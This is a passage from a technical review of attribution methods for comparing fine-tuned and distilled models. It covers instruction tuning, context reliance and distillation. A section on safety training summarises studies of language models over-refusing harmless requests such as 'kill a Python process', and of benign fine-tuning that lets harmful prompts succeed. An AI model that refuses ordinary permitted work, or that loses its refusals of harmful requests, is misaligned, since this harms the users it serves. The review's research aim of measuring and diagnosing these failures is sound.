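Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*. They studied LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. They gave both models prompts from three test sets, marked the instruction sentences in each prompt, and judged whether each response followed them.

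They condensed the scores for each prompt token n in four steps.

1. For every response token m, compute gradient times input, with the probability of m as the target score.
2. Divide by the highest score that any prompt token has for m, multiply by 10 and round up.
3. Set results of 7 or less to zero, which keeps only prompt tokens with more than 70% of the highest score.
4. Combine the remaining scores Sₙₘ into an "importance density", aₙ = Σₘ Sₙₘ / (Σₘ Sₙₘ⁴)^¼.

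The density mostly measures how many response tokens a prompt word influences. If a word has a score of 10 for one response token, its density is 10/10 = 1. If it has a score of 10 for 16 tokens, its density is 160/20 = 8. The paper claims that, when two words have the same total, the one with the higher maximum has the greater density. The formula actually gives that word the lower density, which better suits the aim of finding words that guide the whole response.

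The table gives average densities on instruction words, after a further normalisation to make prompts comparable.

| Test set | Prompts | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 300 | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

The density is higher on average when Vicuna follows the instruction, with p-values below 0.001 on all three sets, but the distributions overlap considerably. The standard deviations are about 0.5, so if the values are roughly normal, a random response that follows its instruction would have a higher density than a random one that doesn't 68% to 76% of the time. The density is therefore useful for comparing averages over many responses but poor for judging a single response.

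The labels also make the link less impressive. Wu and colleagues counted a response as not following the instruction only if it was random text or repeated itself, and they ignored factual errors. A model that copies out the email it should be analysing will get much of its attribution from the email, so a low density on the instruction is almost guaranteed. Repetition can also produce a high density, as when one prompt consisted entirely of instruction and Vicuna repeated it many times.

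Vicuna's density exceeds LLaMA's on every test set. The evidence is weakest on MT-Bench, where the reported p-value of 0.038 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The larger problem is that each model was scored on its own response. LLaMA's averages on Self-Instruct and LIMA are close to those for responses in which Vicuna did not follow the instruction, so the difference may arise largely because LLaMA produces more unhelpful text. Scoring Vicuna's responses in LLaMA would help settle this. The original comparison takes roughly 35 hours, at about 100 seconds per response on two GPUs, and scoring both responses in both models would double that.

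The second step divides by the highest score, so the density, like attribution shares, doesn't show whether the instruction's influence grew in absolute terms.

### Attention before and after tuning

Attention weights take less extra computation to collect, because the model computes them anyway. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared attention in LLaMA with attention in its instruction-tuned descendants Vicuna and Alpaca on about 150 sentences from science articles. For reference, it also measured the difference between two releases of Vicuna 13B that shared their training data but differed slightly in formatting and loss calculation. This reference is similar to a noise floor, although a single pair can't show how much the difference varies. Of the four tuned models, only Vicuna 13B differed from LLaMA by more than the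 reference.

Tuning had a clearer effect on how the models responded to instructions. The researchers put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before each sentence and measured how attention within the sentence changed. With depth, the change shrank in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models. A prefix of five random words did not produce this pattern, so the effect is not just a reaction to extra text.

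An attention weight shows how much a head reads from a position, but not how much this affects the output. Later layers may ignore the information the head passes on. In deeper layers, a position also contains information from other tokens, so attention to it is not necessarily attention to its own token. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) compared attention with the effect of removing parts of the input. For Phi-3.5-mini, attention averaged over all heads predicted this effect poorly. Their method learns a coefficient for each head from 64,000 runs with parts removed, and it did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new response.

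Averaged attention could therefore miss an update that increases the effect of a head's output without changing where the head attends. It could also be accurate for one version but inaccurate for the other, and the comparison would then mix the errors from both versions.

### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Many prompts contain a document as well as an instruction, and a model can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked this choice during instruction tuning. They gave models false biographies, fictional world events and requests to change familiar phrases, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". They then counted how often the response followed the prompt instead of the familiar fact or phrase.

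When Llama2-7B was tuned on the TULU dataset, the average rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the fictional events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving long after the drop began. The same rise and fall appeared with two other model families and two other datasets.

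Comparing only the base model with the final one would show a rise of 5 points and miss the much larger changes in between. On the quotations, the peak came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so even one checkpoint per pass, as in Dhayalkar's experiments, could miss it. These are measurements of outputs, but an attribution profile that separates the document from the question could track the same shift. The target score would be the log-odds of the document's answer against the remembered one.

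Several simple explanations failed to account for the drop on questions about capitals. About 5% of the Alpaca training examples mentioned countries or their capitals, but removing them did not prevent the drop, and neither did training only on examples that included a context. Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context nearly eliminated the drop.

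Goyal and colleagues explain this by a change in which examples dominate training. An example's pull on the correct answer's score is 1 minus that answer's probability. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 5% on examples where the model needs the document and 60% on examples where it already knows the answer. The pulls are 0.95 and 0.40, so training mainly teaches the model to use the document. Once the probabilities reach 98% and 90%, the pulls are 0.02 and 0.10. The examples with known answers now dominate, and the model can improve on them by relying on memory. The researchers prove that this happens in a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions. Attention to the context also rose and fell in Llama2-7B, but they do not treat that as proof that the same mechanism operates in large networks.

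*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) points to the rarity of context-dependent instructions in three tuning datasets. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the drop also occurred on data where every example had a context. But the paper's remedy, marking context-dependent examples with a special token during training, improved performance on tasks that need the context.

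Newer models also tend to follow false context less after tuning, but this depends on how the context is worded. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) presented the same false facts either as one terse sentence or as a coherent passage, using 764 to 870 prompts per model. The table shows how often the models followed the context.

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
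|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

A probe set of coherent passages would have missed most of the change. The change also does not always go in the same direction. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with beliefs stated in the context more than its base version did.

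Pandere and colleagues also attributed the choice between the two answers to attention heads instead of prompt words. On the terse prompts, the rankings of heads before and after tuning had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 to 0.91, even though the models' behavior had changed by 41 to 50 percentage points. They conclude that tuning mostly adjusts the strength of existing heads. An audit that relied on rank correlation could therefore miss a large change in behavior in real models, as it could in the invented "kill" example.

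### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

Two models can also share a starting model and tuning data but differ in how they were tuned. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* trained models to turn building regulations into Python scripts. The tuning methods LoRA and QLoRA both leave the original weights unchanged, but only QLoRA stores them at 4-bit precision. For one LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, the study removed each word of a regulation in turn, except common words such as "the", and measured the change in the log-probability of the whole target script.

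The cosine similarities given earlier (0.45 between LoRA and QLoRA, and about 0.29 between each of them and full fine-tuning) are averages over 79 regulations. The gap is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the tests use the regulations as the sample, so they don't account for variation between random seeds.

Differences in attribution only partly matched differences in output. The study used CodeBERTScore to score generated scripts by their similarity to reference scripts. Full fine-tuning generally scored highest and also had the most distinctive attributions. But QLoRA scored lower than LoRA even though their attributions were the most alike, and the size of the score gap varied between model families. Three training methods give only three pairs to compare, which is too few to establish a relationship.

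The comparison of model sizes suggests an even looser link. Script quality levelled off above about 7 billion parameters, yet the attributions of the 7-billion and 22-billion models had an average similarity of only 0.208, based on just 15 regulations.

The study also reports that attribution in the fully fine-tuned model is more concentrated on phrases such as "pumping capacity", and suggests that this model learned a stronger link between regulation and script. This interpretation is based on a few illustrated examples, and the study cautions that attribution scores do not measure correctness. A more direct test would check whether the scripts differ most for those of the 79 regulations where the attributions differ most, much as Delta-Audit's BAC does for classifiers.

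## Safety training and the words that drive refusals

Safety training can cause over-refusal as well as the refusals it is meant to teach. An attribution profile could show which words each kind of refusal depends on before and after the training. To compute the profile, an auditor first has to express refusal as a single number.

### Refusals as a target score

Refusals tend to begin in a few stock ways, so the usual target score is the log-probability that the reply opens with a phrase such as "I can't". Llama models write this phrase as three tokens, which makes the score a sum:

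log p("I can't") = log p("I") + log p("can" | "I") + log p("'t" | "I can")

The last term matters most because "I can help" starts with the same two tokens as the refusal. If a prompt word raises the probability of "I" from 0.3 to 0.6, it adds 0.69 to the score even if the model goes on to help. Subtracting the log-probability of "I can help" cancels the shared terms and leaves only the terms that distinguish refusing from helping.

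Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured how well the simple score works for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They labelled its responses to 11,000 prompts, of which it refused 3,516. About 88% of these refusals use the phrase "I can't", and the score cannot detect the rest. On a balanced sample, the score distinguished refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.764, where chance is 0.5.

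Habibi and colleagues' scores are also strangely low. They predicted the score from the model's internal features, and the cut-off that best separated refused prompts from answered ones fell between −25.7 and −28.2, depending on the set of prompts. That corresponds to a probability below one in 100 billion. They explain that the score is low even for prompts the model refuses. But the phrase accounts for 88% of refusals, and a model that often starts its replies this way should give the phrase a sizeable probability. The prompt format used for scoring may have differed from the one used to generate the replies. Whatever the cause, it is worth checking that the score is high on prompts the model refuses before attributing it to anything.

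The quality of the score also depends on the model. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), a classifier that used only the probabilities of refusal tokens flagged 96% of the harmful prompts given to Mistral-7B-Instruct, but also 39% of the benign ones. It also did poorly on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The token list does not explain that result, because the newer Qwen3-8B has the same 22 refusal tokens but refuses more consistently. How well the same score measures refusal can therefore change from one version to the next.

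Comparing versions can help choose the tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the chat version's replies to harmful questions, and ranked tokens by how much more probable the chat version made them. The top ten include "I", "'m" and "cannot", but also "or" and "Such". Adding 5 to the logits of the top 50 tokens cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to random tokens left it at 35%. Blocking the top 50 raised the rate only to 41.5%. Boosting these tokens is therefore enough to produce refusals, but most harmful prompts still failed without them, so a score built on a few refusal openings will miss other ways of declining.

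If an update changes the model's usual opening from "I can't" to "I'm sorry", a score based only on "I can't" falls even though the model refuses as often as before. A safer score adds up the probabilities of several openings, collected from both versions' refusals, and the auditor should check its AUROC on each version separately. This kind of score shows drastic changes clearly. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning five models on harmful data cut the probability of a refusal opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

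### Sensitive words in a single model

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, examined why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses harmless requests. For each word of a prompt, they computed the absolute gradient of the loss on a refusal response. When a user asked for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", the words "dangerous" and "explode" had the largest scores and the model refused. When "bold" and "burst" replaced those words, the model complied, and words such as "recipe" and "cake" had the largest scores. Across a larger set of harmless prompts, "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" were among the words that most often ranked in the top three.

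The substitutions are better evidence than the gradients because they show that changing these words changes the response. The gradients alone are not enough to support Wu, Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model neglects the harmless context. Gradients measure how sensitive the score is to each word, so "cake" may have lowered the score considerably despite its small gradient. The absolute values also don't show whether a word counts for or against refusing.

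The choice of prompts also makes sensitive words look more dominant. To generate the prompts, the researchers rewrote requests, partly by inserting sensitive words, until this model refused them. For the attribution analysis, they also told the model in a system prompt to refuse unsafe instructions. The result may therefore not hold for everyday requests.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compared attribution methods on prompts in which annotators had marked the trigger words. For Llama-3.1-8B, SHAP identified the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, Integrated Gradients with 0.76 and feature ablation, a form of occlusion, with 0.71. These figures measure agreement with the annotators' expectations. If a model refused because of an innocuous phrase that nobody had marked, a method would lower its score by correctly identifying that phrase.

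### Fine-tuning with a reflection step

*Think Before Refusal* directly compares versions of 15 base models, each fine-tuned on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. The standard version was trained to answer harmful requests with a plain refusal, while the reflection versions were trained to explain the request briefly before refusing, using explanations written either by the model itself or by GPT-4. The standard version of Llama-2-7B answered 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 79% for the version trained on its own explanations and 92% for the version trained on GPT-4's. All three versions complied with 2% to 3% of the unsafe prompts.

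To find out why, the researchers replaced sensitive words with neutral ones, such as "kill" with "love", and measured the effect on the refusal words in the response. This is a form of occlusion, with a neutral word as the baseline. The effect was smaller in the reflection version, and the researchers conclude that reflection makes the model rely less on sensitive words.

This conclusion rests on five instructions and one model, Llama-2-7B. The researchers describe the five as safe prompts from XSTest, but the ones they show include "How to kill a person?" and "How to make cocaine?", which are harmful. A lower attribution for "kill" in a harmful request doesn't explain why the model stopped refusing questions about Python processes, and it might be undesirable.

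The reflection complicates the comparison because a model that first writes that the user wants to kill someone can base its refusal on that sentence. If the substitution changes the prompt but not that sentence, the influence of "kill" will seem to shrink because it now passes through the generated text. Letting the model write a new reflection after each substitution would capture this indirect influence, but the two versions would then no longer be scoring a fixed response.

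In the same study, the researchers also varied the share of safety examples that included a reflection from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and over-refusal fell as the share rose. When half of the examples included a reflection, the model answered the Python question hesitantly, first advising against killing the process and then suggesting a restart. Attribution profiles of these 11 versions on a few hundred safe prompts would provide a better test, showing whether the influence of sensitive words declines along with over-refusal.

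### Harmless wording learned from harmful examples

Training a model to refuse a whole harmful request can link the request's ordinary wording to refusal, as well as its sensitive words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless cues refusal triggers. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them "legally and securely".

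They then tested whether safety-trained models refused these cleaned-up requests and three sets of increasingly loose paraphrases. The loosest paraphrase of the cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows refusal rates after training that gave harmful examples 20% of the weight and benign examples the rest. Other developers had largely removed the Llama 3 model's refusals. For Llama 2, each training refusal followed a short affirmative opening, a technique meant to make safety training more robust.

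| Requests | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up training requests | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Close paraphrases | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Loose paraphrases | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals become less common as the wording moves away from the training data, which the theory predicts. Llama 2 showed part of this gradient before safety training, so the increases in its refusal rate are more informative than the final rates. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for the cleaned-up requests and by 29 for the loose paraphrases. Xue and colleagues also found that activations for ordinary requests were closer to those for the triggers when the model refused than when it answered.

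The most persuasive evidence comes from their remedy. They replaced the benign part of the training data, about 22,000 general instructions, with 248 examples that paired the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers. This reduced the Llama 3 model's refusals from 57% to 21% on a set of ordinary user requests and from 96% to 1% on a set of grade-school maths problems. With looser paraphrases of the same requests, the model still refused 55% to 60% of the ordinary requests, which suggests that the match in wording matters. The remedy also raised the success rate of harmful prompts on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%.

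None of these experiments measures attributions for individual words, so they don't show which parts of the harmless wording trigger refusals. They do show that tracking only sensitive words would be a mistake. Grade-school maths problems contain hardly any sensitive words, and a model that refuses 96% of them has probably come to refuse almost everything. Such a change may appear mostly in the score at the baseline, or in the attributions of general phrases such as "Explain the steps".

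### A refusal profile for comparing versions

For an audit, these findings suggest dividing each prompt into four groups of words and adding up the signed attributions in each:

- sensitive words, such as "kill";
- context that settles whether the request is harmless, such as "a Python process" or "a person";
- general request wording, such as "How do I";
- the formatting tokens of the chat template.

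The auditor should mark the groups before computing any attributions, and report the target score at the baseline with the attributions. XSTest is a good probe set because it contains unsafe prompts that contrast with its safe ones. Each pair keeps the sensitive word but changes the context, so if a model responds to the whole request, the context should have a negative attribution in the safe prompt and a positive one in the unsafe prompt.

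Two versions can refuse equally often and still differ on this profile. In the invented example below, the target score is the log-odds of a refusal, and general wording and the template contribute nothing.

| Version and request | Baseline | "kill" | Context | Target score | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "How do I kill a Python process?" | −1 | +3 | −4 | −2 | 12% |
| A, "How do I kill a person?" | −1 | +3 | +1 | +3 | 95% |
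| B, "How do I kill a Python process?" | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 12% |
| B, "How do I kill a person?" | −1 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +3 | 95% |

The outputs are identical, but version A reacts strongly to "kill" and needs a strong harmless context to cancel it, while version B relies mainly on who or what the user wants to kill. A less familiar request reveals the difference. If the context in "How do I kill the stage lights?" contributes −1 in both versions, A refuses with a probability of 73% and B with 18%.

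Real models can also refuse at similar rates on standard benchmarks but at different rates on other prompts. Wu, Li and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version they fine-tuned on safety data and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original refused 11% of XSTest's safe prompts and the fine-tuned version refused 10%. Both refused 14% on a second benchmark. On prompts designed to provoke refusals from the original model, the original refused 65% and the fine-tuned version 45%. The researchers computed attributions only for the original, so it isn't known whether an attribution profile on XSTest would have predicted this gap.

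A profile can also use prompts that contribute little to a refusal rate. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a model without further fine-tuning refused 6.5% (±2.4 percentage points) of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The rate reflects only a few of the prompts, but every prompt has a target score, which can change long before the response does.

The chat template needs separate treatment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that in many chat models, the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply have activations that clearly separate harmful from harmless requests. These tokens are the same in every prompt, but their activations differ because the model gathers information about the request at their positions. Removing them could therefore disrupt refusals of every kind, and a high attribution for the template would not mean that the template itself makes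 refusal more likely. The change in the template's share of attribution between versions, or between the two halves of a prompt pair, is more useful.

Both model versions need the same prompt template, even if the developer changed it with the update. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with five different templates and found that safety declined with all of them, but generally less with chat-style templates than with plain-text ones. Auditing both versions under the old template and again under the new one would separate the effect of the template from that of the weights.

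### When the refusal signal survives

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without any harmful data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 examples, until no harmful prompt in their benchmark succeeded. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on 100 ordinary instructions, after which 59.6% of the harmful prompts succeeded. When they used LoRA instead, 11% succeeded. The full fine-tune also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 63% to 47%, but the change in refusals was much larger.

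To see where refusal was lost, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and so estimates which token the model would produce if it stopped there. At each layer, they computed

margin = highest logit among refusal tokens − highest logit among compliance tokens.

In the safety-trained model, the refusal logit rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance logit. After ordinary fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose, but the compliance logit rose earlier and further. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer leads to a refusal.

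Their recovery experiments support this. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights, and fine-tuning on ten safety examples reduced it to zero. But in a model with less initial safety training, the opening phrase lowered the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

The evidence that the final layer is responsible needs careful interpretation. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation at the first position of the reply with the safety-trained model's, one layer at a time. Replacing it after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin, but only the output step remains after that layer, so this replacement would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage occurred. Replacements at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the altered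 late layers push the model back towards compliance.

Whether a profile of the prompt would show such a change depends on how the late layers have changed. Attribution covers the entire computation from prompt to output, so it can reflect a change in the late layers. The following invented example shows three ways a model could lose its refusal to the request "How do I kill my neighbour?" As before, the target score is the log-odds of refusing.

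| Change to the model | Baseline | "kill" | "my neighbour" | Target score | Probability of refusal | Share of "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +4 | +2 | +4 | 98% | 67% |
| Compliance favoured on every prompt | −8 | +4 | +2 | −2 | 12% | 67% |
| All words count for less | −2 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 67% |
| "kill" loses most of its effect | −2 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 38% | 33% |

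In the second row, every delta-attribution is zero, and the change shows only in the baseline's score. In the third, the L1 size of the delta-attribution is 4.5, but shares, ranks and cosine similarity stay the same. In the last row, the L1 size is also 4.5, but the shares change. An audit that reported only shares would miss the first two of these three failures.

Guo and colleagues report the margin for harmful prompts but not for a neutral baseline, so their measurements can't show which row is closest to the truth. Measuring the margin in both versions on an empty request would be a simple first step. An auditor could also attribute the refusal and compliance logits separately. If the refusal signal survives, the words of a harmful request should contribute about as much to the refusal logit as before, while the compliance logit, its baseline or both should rise. Adding the same amount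 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the auditor would first have to subtract the average logit in each version. Even then, the profile would not identify the layers involved, because that requires comparing activations.

### Evidence from successive versions

There is little direct evidence on tracking refusal profiles across releases. The substitution test with five instructions compares two fine-tunes of one base model. *Refuse without Refusal* comes closer to an audit. It studies how explicit refusal statements in the training data affect false refusals, and as part of this it compares token attributions for Llama-3.1-8B across training conditions and sorts them into types by hand. But the training conditions are alternative ways of training one model, not successive releases, and neither study shows how much a refusal profile varies when only the seed changes.

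In *SAFEEVO*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3-8B for refusal circuits, small sets of neurons that can produce refusals on their own, and followed them through 20 checkpoints of safety training. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, but some of this apparent drift may come from the search method. Independent searches on a single checkpoint found circuits that shared only 26% of their components. The circuits from neighbouring checkpoints overlapped more because each search started from the previous circuit. Repeating such a search on an unchanged checkpoint, again starting from the previous circuit, would show how much of the drift the search produces.

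## Distillation: does the student rely on what the teacher relied on?

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. For image classifiers, these are usually the probabilities the teacher gives to each class, which contain more information than the correct label alone. Unlike a fine-tuned model, the student often starts from random weights instead of the earlier model's weights.

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose a teacher scores photos of birds as 4 × bird + 0 × background, where each cue is +1 for water and −1 for land. If every waterbird in the training photos is on water and every landbird is on land, the teacher scores each photo 4 or −4, and a student that computes 1 × bird + 3 × background gives the same scores. Their attributions still differ. For a waterbird on water, with a baseline of zero, the teacher attributes 4 to the bird and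 0 to the background, while the student attributes 1 and 3. Their scores differ only on photos that break the pattern, such as a waterbird on land, which the teacher scores 4 and the student scores −2.

If the training photos included such exceptions, the student could match the teacher's scores only by using the same weights. This is one way distillation can pass on what the teacher relies on as well as its answers. Training on correct labels instead would leave the student more freedom, since any student that weighted the bird more heavily than the background would get them right. Large networks, however, have far more freedom than the student in this example. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes students that agree with their teacher on an image but, after a small change to the image, predict a different label from the teacher or have very different confidence.

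### The independent student as a control

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2022) tested whether distillation brings a student's attribution maps closer to the teacher's. They used ImageNet, a large photo collection, and two pairs of networks: a ResNet50 teacher with a ResNet18 student, and a VGG19 teacher with a VGG11 student. For each pair, they also trained an independent student, which had the same architecture as the distilled one but no teacher. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for the correct class on 5,000 test images and counted how often the distilled student's map was the closer of the two:

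win rate = share of images where cos(teacher, distilled) > cos(teacher, independent)

The comparison needs an independent student because good classifiers tend to rely on the object, so a distilled student's map would resemble the teacher's even if distillation had transferred nothing. Both students share an architecture, a set of training images and a random seed, so this general resemblance should affect them equally. If the teacher made no difference, each student's map would be the closer match to the teacher's about half the time. Comparing two independent students with different seeds gave about 50%, as expected.

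The study covered three distillation methods. KL trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities, and Hint trains it to match activations in a middle layer. CRD trains the student so that the two networks' late-layer activations are similar for the same image and dissimilar for images of different classes. For both pairs of networks, win rates were clearly above 50% with KL and CRD but only somewhat above 50% with Hint. The paper plots the win rates but doesn't list their values.

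A win rate does not show how much closer the maps are. It would be 100% if the teacher's map had a similarity of 0.71 with the distilled student's and 0.70 with the independent student's on every image. The results also average only two training runs, so seed noise is a bigger concern than the number of images.

Comparing with the independent student also cannot separate the influence of this teacher from the effect of having any teacher. The distilled ResNet18 students were slightly more accurate than the independent one (up to 71.0%, compared with 70.0%), and better classifiers may resemble each other more. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) raises this problem for agreement between predicted labels. For example, if three unrelated models are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of images, the first and third can agree on at most 60%, while the second and third must agree on at least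 70%. The paper therefore adds a second control, a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher.

Ojha and colleagues used this control for sensitivity to colour, but not for attribution maps. They trained one ResNet50 teacher on images with altered colours and another on ordinary images, then distilled both into ResNet18 students that never saw altered colours. The table shows how often each student gave an image the same label after its colours changed.

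| Teacher | Independent student | KL | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on altered colours | 71.3% | 82.1% | 72.2% | 79.4% |
| Trained on ordinary images | 71.3% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 71.3% |

With KL, about 8 of the 11 percentage points gained depend on the particular teacher. With CRD the whole gain does, and with Hint no gain depends on the teacher. The teacher-dependent gains are stronger evidence of inheritance than the win rates because a general benefit of distillation can't explain them.

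### How far the maps move

In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) had already measured how much a student's maps differ from its teacher's. They distilled a VGG16 network into students with a half, a quarter or an eighth as many channels in each layer. The networks had to recognise the objects in photos from PASCAL VOC, where a photo can have several labels.

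The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100. Point accuracy is how often the highest value in the Grad-CAM map falls inside the object's outline. The researchers evaluated each model's maps only on images it classified correctly, to keep classification errors from distorting the comparison.

| Network | mAP | Point accuracy | Cosine similarity to the teacher's maps |
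|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.8 | 80.2% | |
| Half-width student | 83.8 | 72.0% | 0.705 |
| Quarter-width student | 81.3 | 68.9% | 0.650 |
| Eighth-width student | 76.9 | 67.3% | 0.563 |

Park and colleagues conclude that compressed networks can classify an image correctly while relying on the wrong parts of it. That holds for individual images, but the students performed worse than the teacher overall, with mAP 8 to 15 points lower. The teacher also started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the students started from random weights, which may account for some of the difference. Pruning, which deletes weights from the teacher, changed the maps less. A network with 3% of its weights left had a similarity of 0.790 and an mAP of 87.4.

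The similarities are hard to interpret because Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine similarity. Two maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75, and two that each highlighted a random 30% of the image would have about 0.3. A student trained independently of the teacher would have provided a reference point. The steady decline in similarity as students get smaller is better evidence that compression changes the maps, and the drop in point accuracy supports this conclusion.

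The two studies are compatible, because distillation can bring a student's maps closer to the teacher's and still leave them quite different.

### Reversed backgrounds and two teachers

In later work, the inheritance looks weaker than the win rates might suggest. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the bird example with real networks in *Good Teachers Explain*. In their training photos, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. The teacher, a ResNet-50, had been trained to focus on the bird. The researchers tested its students on photos with the backgrounds reversed.

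The experiment compared plain distillation with a version that also trains the student to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps. The table gives results on the reversed photos.

| Student | Accuracy, plain | Agreement with teacher, plain | Accuracy, maps matched | Agreement with teacher, maps matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 55.5% | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 59.0% | 37.8% | 68.7% |
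| MobileNet | 22.3% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 57.1% | 37.0% | 68.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the plainly distilled students mostly followed the background rather than the bird, which the teacher was meant to rely on. For ResNet-18 students, tests on photos with the usual backgrounds did not fully reveal the differences between distillation methods.

The teacher also misclassified at least 35% of the reversed photos. With two classes, its accuracy can exceed a student's by at most the rate at which they disagree, so the ConvNeXt results limit the teacher's accuracy to 20.5% + 44.5% = 65%. Some of the students' reliance on backgrounds may therefore come from the teacher, so agreement measures inheritance better than accuracy does here. Much longer training and blending pairs of training images both raised agreement for ResNet-18, so plain distillation may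 transfer more if it runs long enough.

A second experiment compares two teachers, both trained on PASCAL VOC to give well-localised explanations but by different criteria. One placed 75.7% of its attribution inside human-drawn object boxes, and the other placed 65.0%. Their plainly distilled students placed 60.1% and 58.9% inside the boxes, compared with 50.0% for a student without a teacher. The gap of 10.7 percentage points between the teachers shrank to 1.2 points between their students, so the students' gains of 9 or 10 points over the student without a teacher may owe little to what was specific to each teacher. The gains could reflect tendencies that both teachers shared, or an effect of distillation in general.

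### Comparing distillation methods in 2026

How much a student inherits also depends on how it is distilled. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi et al., 2026) introduced SubDistill for cases where the student needs only a few of the teacher's classes. It trains the student to match the teacher's activations at several layers, but only along the directions most relevant to those classes.

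The researchers distilled a ResNet18 into a narrower version that distinguishes kinds of wading bird. They computed relevance maps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They divided the images into 8-by-8-pixel patches and calculated the Pearson correlation between the teacher's and the student's patch scores.

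SubDistill students had a higher correlation with the teacher than students trained on outputs alone or with VKD, another method that matches activations. The lead grew when only 25% of the training data was available. SubDistill also came first on trucks and domestic cats. It still came first when Integrated Gradients or sampled Shapley values replaced LRP, so the result does not depend on one attribution method.

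It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from greater accuracy. With 25% of the data, the students reached 83.5% accuracy from outputs alone, 87.9% with VKD and 89.7% with SubDistill. The comparison also has no student trained independently of the teacher, so it ranks the distillation methods but doesn't show how much of the correlation any of them caused.

### Teachers and students with different architectures

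Fine-tuned versions of one model usually have the same layers, the same way of dividing up the input, and similar output scales. A teacher and its student may share none of these.

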